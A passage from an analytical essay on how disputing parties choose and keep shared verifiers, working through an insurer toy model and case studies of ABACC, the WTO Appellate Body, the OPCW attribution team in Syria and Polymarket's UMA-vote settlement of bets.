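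The ten crashes also have to come soon enough. With one crash a year and a discount rate of 10%, all future savings are worth 4/0.1 = 40 today, which only equals the cost of reaching the agreement. With ten crashes a year, the agreement pays for itself in about a year, but each year the insurers hold out for a better deal costs them another 40 in lost savings. If they have to renegotiate after every eight crashes, perhaps because each update to the program starts a new argument, they spend 40 each time to save 32.

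Reuse therefore makes a verifier more valuable, but according to Fearon it can also make the parties fight harder over it. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether the parties know whom the verifier will favour.

Suppose that in doubtful cases Northern's program blames the driver behind and Southern's blames the driver in front, and that the choice shifts 10 from one insurer to the other. When they argue about a crash that has already happened, both know whose customer was behind, so each knows exactly which program it wants. Before the crashes happen, each insurer's customers are equally likely to be in front or behind. Over 100 doubtful crashes, neither program gives either insurer an advantage on average. Luck will typically leave one of them ahead by about

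10 × √100 = 100,

or 1 per crash instead of 10. In this case, reuse reduces how much is at stake in each dispute.

Now suppose Northern insures cautious drivers, who are in front in 60% of these crashes. A program that blames the driver behind then gains Northern

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

per crash on average, or 200 over 100 crashes and 2,000 over 1,000. Luck tends to even out, but a known advantage keeps growing. The two deals in Fearon's model are like this, since each state knows from the start which one it prefers. So the parties should choose early, and they should also look for advantages that they can already predict and compensate for them. Southern might accept the program if Northern paid it 2 for every doubtful crash.

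Moving the dispute also helps only if the verifier is easier to inspect than the claims it checks. A 26-line checker for a 280-line program clearly meets this condition. So does a rule that the driver behind pays unless a film shows otherwise, because both insurers' directors can read it and see what it does. A 100,000-line program for judging crashes probably doesn't. If the two insurers had to spend 400 to examine it, on top of the 40 for reaching agreement, they would need 110 crashes to break even.

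A simple rule will sometimes blame the wrong driver, and the insurers have to weigh those mistakes against what they save. Suppose the rule costs nothing to inspect, while the long program costs 400 but its greater accuracy is worth an average of 3 per crash. The rule pays for itself after ten crashes and the program after 110, but the program becomes the better choice after about 133. Two large insurers might have that many crashes to settle within a month, though two small ones might never have that many.

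If the parties have only one old crash to settle, both know whose car was behind, and neither can read the other's program, they would do better to split the repair bill.

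## What happens when the losing side rejects the verifier?

Suppose Northern and Southern, the two motor insurers, agree on a program for judging crashes. Three years later, Southern has paid out far more than it expected. It could complain about any of four things:

- *The facts.* The program got particular crashes wrong.
- *The rule.* It is unfair to blame the driver behind.
- *The appointments.* The engineer who maintains the program favours Northern.
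- *The mandate.* The agreement covered cars, and the program has started judging lorries.

New photographs might settle an argument about one crash, but they can't show whether the agreement covers lorries. Southern may also raise the complaint most likely to stop the program, even if its real objection is something else.

Governments and gamblers have made similar complaints about a trade court, a team of chemical weapons investigators and a vote that settles bets. A nuclear inspectorate in South America has largely avoided such complaints. These four cases can't show how often shared verifiers fail, and a court that stops working attracts much more attention than an inspectorate that works quietly for 35 years.

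### Two countries that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for decades, and both developed uranium enrichment in secret. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its nuclear material. After both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites.

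The first reciprocal inspections took place in November 1990, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both congresses approved the treaty within five months, which Marzo (2025) takes as a sign of strong political support.

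Brazil and Argentina each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. Most of the inspectors work for nuclear organisations in their own countries, and ABACC calls on them for particular inspections. Inspectors from each country inspect sites in the other. ABACC lists 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras on its website.

Much of the inspectors' work resembles stocktaking. If a plant started the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, received 120 and shipped 100, it should have 520. If they find 515, they need to know whether the missing 5 kilograms reflect a measurement error or a theft.

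Argentina and Brazil could agree to overlook each other's missing uranium, so other countries had reason to want an outside check. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC, their joint inspection agency, signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement took effect in March 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 between the Republic of Argentina* (1994) gives the text. The IAEA now inspects the same sites as ABACC and draws its own conclusions.

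The best-known dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens, saying it wanted to protect their design. The two sides eventually agreed that inspectors could see more of the surrounding pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. Brazil accepted that inspectors could come and disputed only how much they could see.

ABACC also gives each country a reason to cooperate, because a government that turned away the other's inspectors could expect the same in return. But neither country has publicly accused the other of hiding a weapons programme, so nobody knows how ABACC would cope with such an accusation. The two governments had also begun to trust each other before they created ABACC, and that trust may explain more of its success than its rules do.

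### Appeals that nobody can hear

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts decides the case. Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. A ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, opposes it, so the loser can't block it. But the WTO appoints Appellate Body members by consensus, so a single country can block an appointment.

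The United States began using this veto in 2016. With seven members on four-year terms, an average of 7/4 = 1.75 terms end each year. It takes five departures to leave fewer than three members, so a country that blocks every appointment and reappointment can stop all appeals in about

5 / 1.75 ≈ 2.9 years.

The United States took a little longer because it didn't block every appointment at first. On 10 December 2019, two members' terms expired, leaving only one member.

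A country that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the ruling never takes effect. WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala says such a case "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). She also insists that the wider system works, and members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that a WTO official counted 25 such appeals and said many countries choose not to appeal so that the ruling can take effect.

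The United States objected to Appellate Body members finishing cases after their terms had expired, missing a 90-day deadline and treating their earlier rulings as precedents. Above all, it accused them of inventing obligations that no country had accepted. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that in October 2026 American officials cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

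Defenders answered that the Appellate Body's own procedures allowed its members to finish their cases, and that replacing them midway would cause delays. In 2019 other countries drafted limits on the disputed practices, but the United States first wanted to know why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing limits. The other WTO members also point out that the organization's rules require them to fill Appellate Body vacancies as they arise, even during reform talks.

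These replies don't fully answer the American complaint, because new appointees could keep interpreting the rules the same way. WTO members can overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they have never used this power. Blocking appointments was therefore the strongest pressure the United States could apply. It also deprived every other country of appeals, including countries that had no part in the rulings the Americans disliked.

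### A replacement for those who want one

Van Luchene (2022) describes how the European Union, working with Canada, took the lead on an interim solution. In April 2020 a group of members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. It relies on an existing WTO rule that lets two countries send a dispute to arbitration:

1. The participants promise in advance not to appeal into the void against each other.
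2. A panel gives its ruling to the two sides before the WTO formally publishes it.
3. A side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend the case, and three arbitrators from an agreed pool hear the appeal.
4. If neither side appeals, the panel's ruling takes effect.

According to the European Commission's *The WTO multi-party interim appeal arrangement gets operational* (2020), the participants named a pool of ten arbitrators in July 2020. In the first appeal, brought by Colombia, the arbitrators reversed one of the panel's findings and upheld three. A second award followed in 2025 (Aceris Law). A promise not to appeal into the void can also lead to settlements and to rulings that nobody appeals, so two awards in five years don't necessarily mean the arrangement has failed. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, therefore counts appeals that countries chose not to make as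 well as those they sent to arbitration or into the void.

The arrangement binds only the countries that join, and the United States hasn't joined. Lester, in *Would the United States Join the MPIA?*, thinks this makes WTO dispute settlement less effective. In February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. It also appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to that body, which has no members (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

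By 24 November 2026, 132 members had asked 102 times for the vacant posts on the WTO's Appellate Body to be filled. At that day's meeting, the United States also refused Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs. It can normally refuse only the first such request, but if a panel then rules for Brazil, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

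Even countries outside the MPIA don't have to appeal into the void. In July 2026 a panel reported on China's complaint about Türkiye's treatment of Chinese electric vehicles. The two countries have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone adopting the report while they talk, and they now have until 17 December to reach a deal.

### Who may name the attacker?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans such weapons. At first, its investigators in Syria could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had. In 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN–OPCW team to name those responsible. Two years later the team blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

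Russia disputed the finding. It complained that the investigators hadn't visited the town and argued that the bomb might have exploded on the ground instead of falling from an aircraft. Better evidence could in principle have answered these objections, but Russia also vetoed the team's renewal.

Other countries then turned to the OPCW's members. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) reports that in June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers. That was 77% in favor, above the required two-thirds.

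This time Russia objected to the mandate. The Russian delegation to the OPCW (2018) argued that members could add the power to assign blame only by amending the treaty. Russia's UN ambassador said that only the Security Council could legitimately set up a body with that power, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

Russia could have blocked either route, since a single vote against an amendment defeats it and Russia has a veto in the Security Council, but that doesn't make its legal argument wrong. A rule that amendments need unanimity offers little protection if a majority can make the same change by calling it a decision. In the decision's favor, the treaty lets two-thirds of the members decide matters of substance when they can't reach consensus, and naming attackers arguably helps to enforce the ban. Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*,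 thought the decision strengthened chemical weapons control.

The new team started work in 2019. It may investigate only attacks in Syria where other OPCW investigators found that chemical weapons had been used or probably used, and where the earlier joint team had reached no conclusion about who was responsible (OPCW, 2019). So it couldn't reopen the Khan Shaykhun case. In 2021, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's treaty rights. By January 2026, the team had named the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

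The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites that inspectors had been unable to enter. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the sites held undeclared bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun and in an earlier attack on Ltamenah, which the new team had blamed on the old government. The OPCW's inspectors confirmed the find themselves, so it doesn't depend on the word of the new rulers, who have an obvious interest in blaming the old ones. The find is strong evidence that the old government hid chemical munitions, though it doesn't prove who dropped any particular bomb.

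The OPCW's findings also cannot show whether the 2018 vote was lawful. A government could accept every finding and still think that the OPCW exceeded its powers. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*. If the OPCW finds more bombs, that is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects the organisation.

### Bets that token holders settle

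Polymarket is a website where people bet on questions about the news. A "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. For many questions, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA have the final say:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond.
2. If nobody challenges the answer within a set time, it stands.
3. A challenger also puts up a bond. The first challenge usually leads to a new proposal, and a second one sends the question to a vote.
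4. UMA holders vote in proportion to the tokens they hold.

Letting token holders vote on contested answers takes little work when the answer is obvious, because most questions never reach a vote. It also gives voters a reason to be honest, since their tokens may lose value if people stop trusting the results. But a voter can still profit from a false result. Suppose a voter holds tokens worth $4 million and stands to win $1 million if the answer is yes. If a false "yes" cuts the token's price by 10%, the voter loses $400,000 on the tokens and still comes out $600,000 ahead.

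In March 2025 people had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the implied chance of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two sides had announced no agreement. The bond for proposing an answer was only $750. The market paid out on "yes", and many users blamed a large holder of UMA tokens.

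That holder controlled 25% of the votes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). If a simple majority decides, someone with a quarter of the votes needs just over a third of the remaining votes to win. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

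A few months later, gamblers argued over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million was at stake. Everyone could see the same photographs of his dark jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but UMA holders decided it wasn't one. Unlike the minerals dispute, which was over whether something had happened, this one was over what the word "suit" meant.

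*The Wall Street Journal* looked into the voters in May 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's summary of the findings, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, a voter had money on the outcome. These figures don't show that voters with bets changed the results, but a court would normally exclude a judge who had bet on the case.

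### Repairs that leave the voters in place

In August 2025 UMA began allowing only people with good records to propose answers on Polymarket, though anyone could still challenge an answer. This should prevent some careless proposals, but it didn't change who votes.

It didn't prevent arguments about wording either. One question asked whether Strategy, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May and disclosed this on 1 June. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count (Frances (2026), in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*). Requiring timely confirmation is reasonable, but people should know the rule before they bet. In June, gamblers were also arguing over a $345 million market on peace with Iran, because the question required a "permanent" deal and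 the two sides had reached an interim one (Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Polymarket has since built a new system that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for using it in new markets. A price feed can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin, but not a bet about a suit. Polymarket also had the system's code formally verified, which can help ensure that it pays out according to the recorded answer, even if that answer is wrong.

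### Who can block what

| Verifier | Can one party block appointments? | Who can change the rules? | What if it stops working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Yes, by not naming its own members | Both governments together | The IAEA can still inspect |
| Appellate Body | Yes | WTO members, normally by consensus | The loser can freeze a ruling |
| OPCW team | No | Two-thirds of members, though Russia disputes this | The Security Council could act, but Russia has a veto |
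| UMA vote | No, anyone can buy votes | UMA holders and Polymarket | Polymarket can use another source for new markets |

The WTO's founders made rulings almost impossible to block but left it easy to block the appointment of the people who make them. It would help to set a deadline for appointments and have an outside official fill any seat still vacant after it, much as an arbitration agency can appoint an arbitrator when the parties fail to. But a powerful country might then ignore the rulings or leave the WTO. UMA has no appointments to block, and its experience shows that removing vetoes can leave a verifier vulnerable to control by whoever has the most money.

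The parties face a similar choice when deciding how to approve rule changes. Requiring unanimity protects each party from a verifier it never agreed to, but it lets any one party block the correction of a mistake. A majority can fix mistakes, but the outvoted side may then say, as Russia does, that this isn't what it agreed to. Applying changes only to future disputes would make them easier to accept. Gamblers would have had less reason to complain about Polymarket's note on confirmation if the note had applied only to later bets.

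A party can also stop accepting a verifier without formally leaving. The United States remains in the WTO and can still bring complaints against other countries, while appealing the rulings it loses to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear them. This is harder under ABACC, because Brazil could hardly expect to keep inspecting Argentine nuclear plants if it barred Argentine inspectors from its own.

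How much a rejection matters depends on what the losing side controls. Polymarket already holds the gamblers' money, so it can pay the winners even if the losers reject the result. The WTO has to rely on the losing country to change its own policy, or on the winning country to retaliate with tariffs. The OPCW could blame Syria without Syria's consent, but its inspectors couldn't search the hidden sites until a new government let them in.

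Northern and Southern can prepare for a rejection by paying deposits in advance and letting a university choose a replacement engineer if they can't agree on one. They also need a fallback in case the program stops. They would do better to keep using the last version they both accepted until they agree on a new one than to split every bill equally. If Southern currently pays 60% of the total, an equal split would save it a sixth of its costs and give it a reason to sabotage the program.
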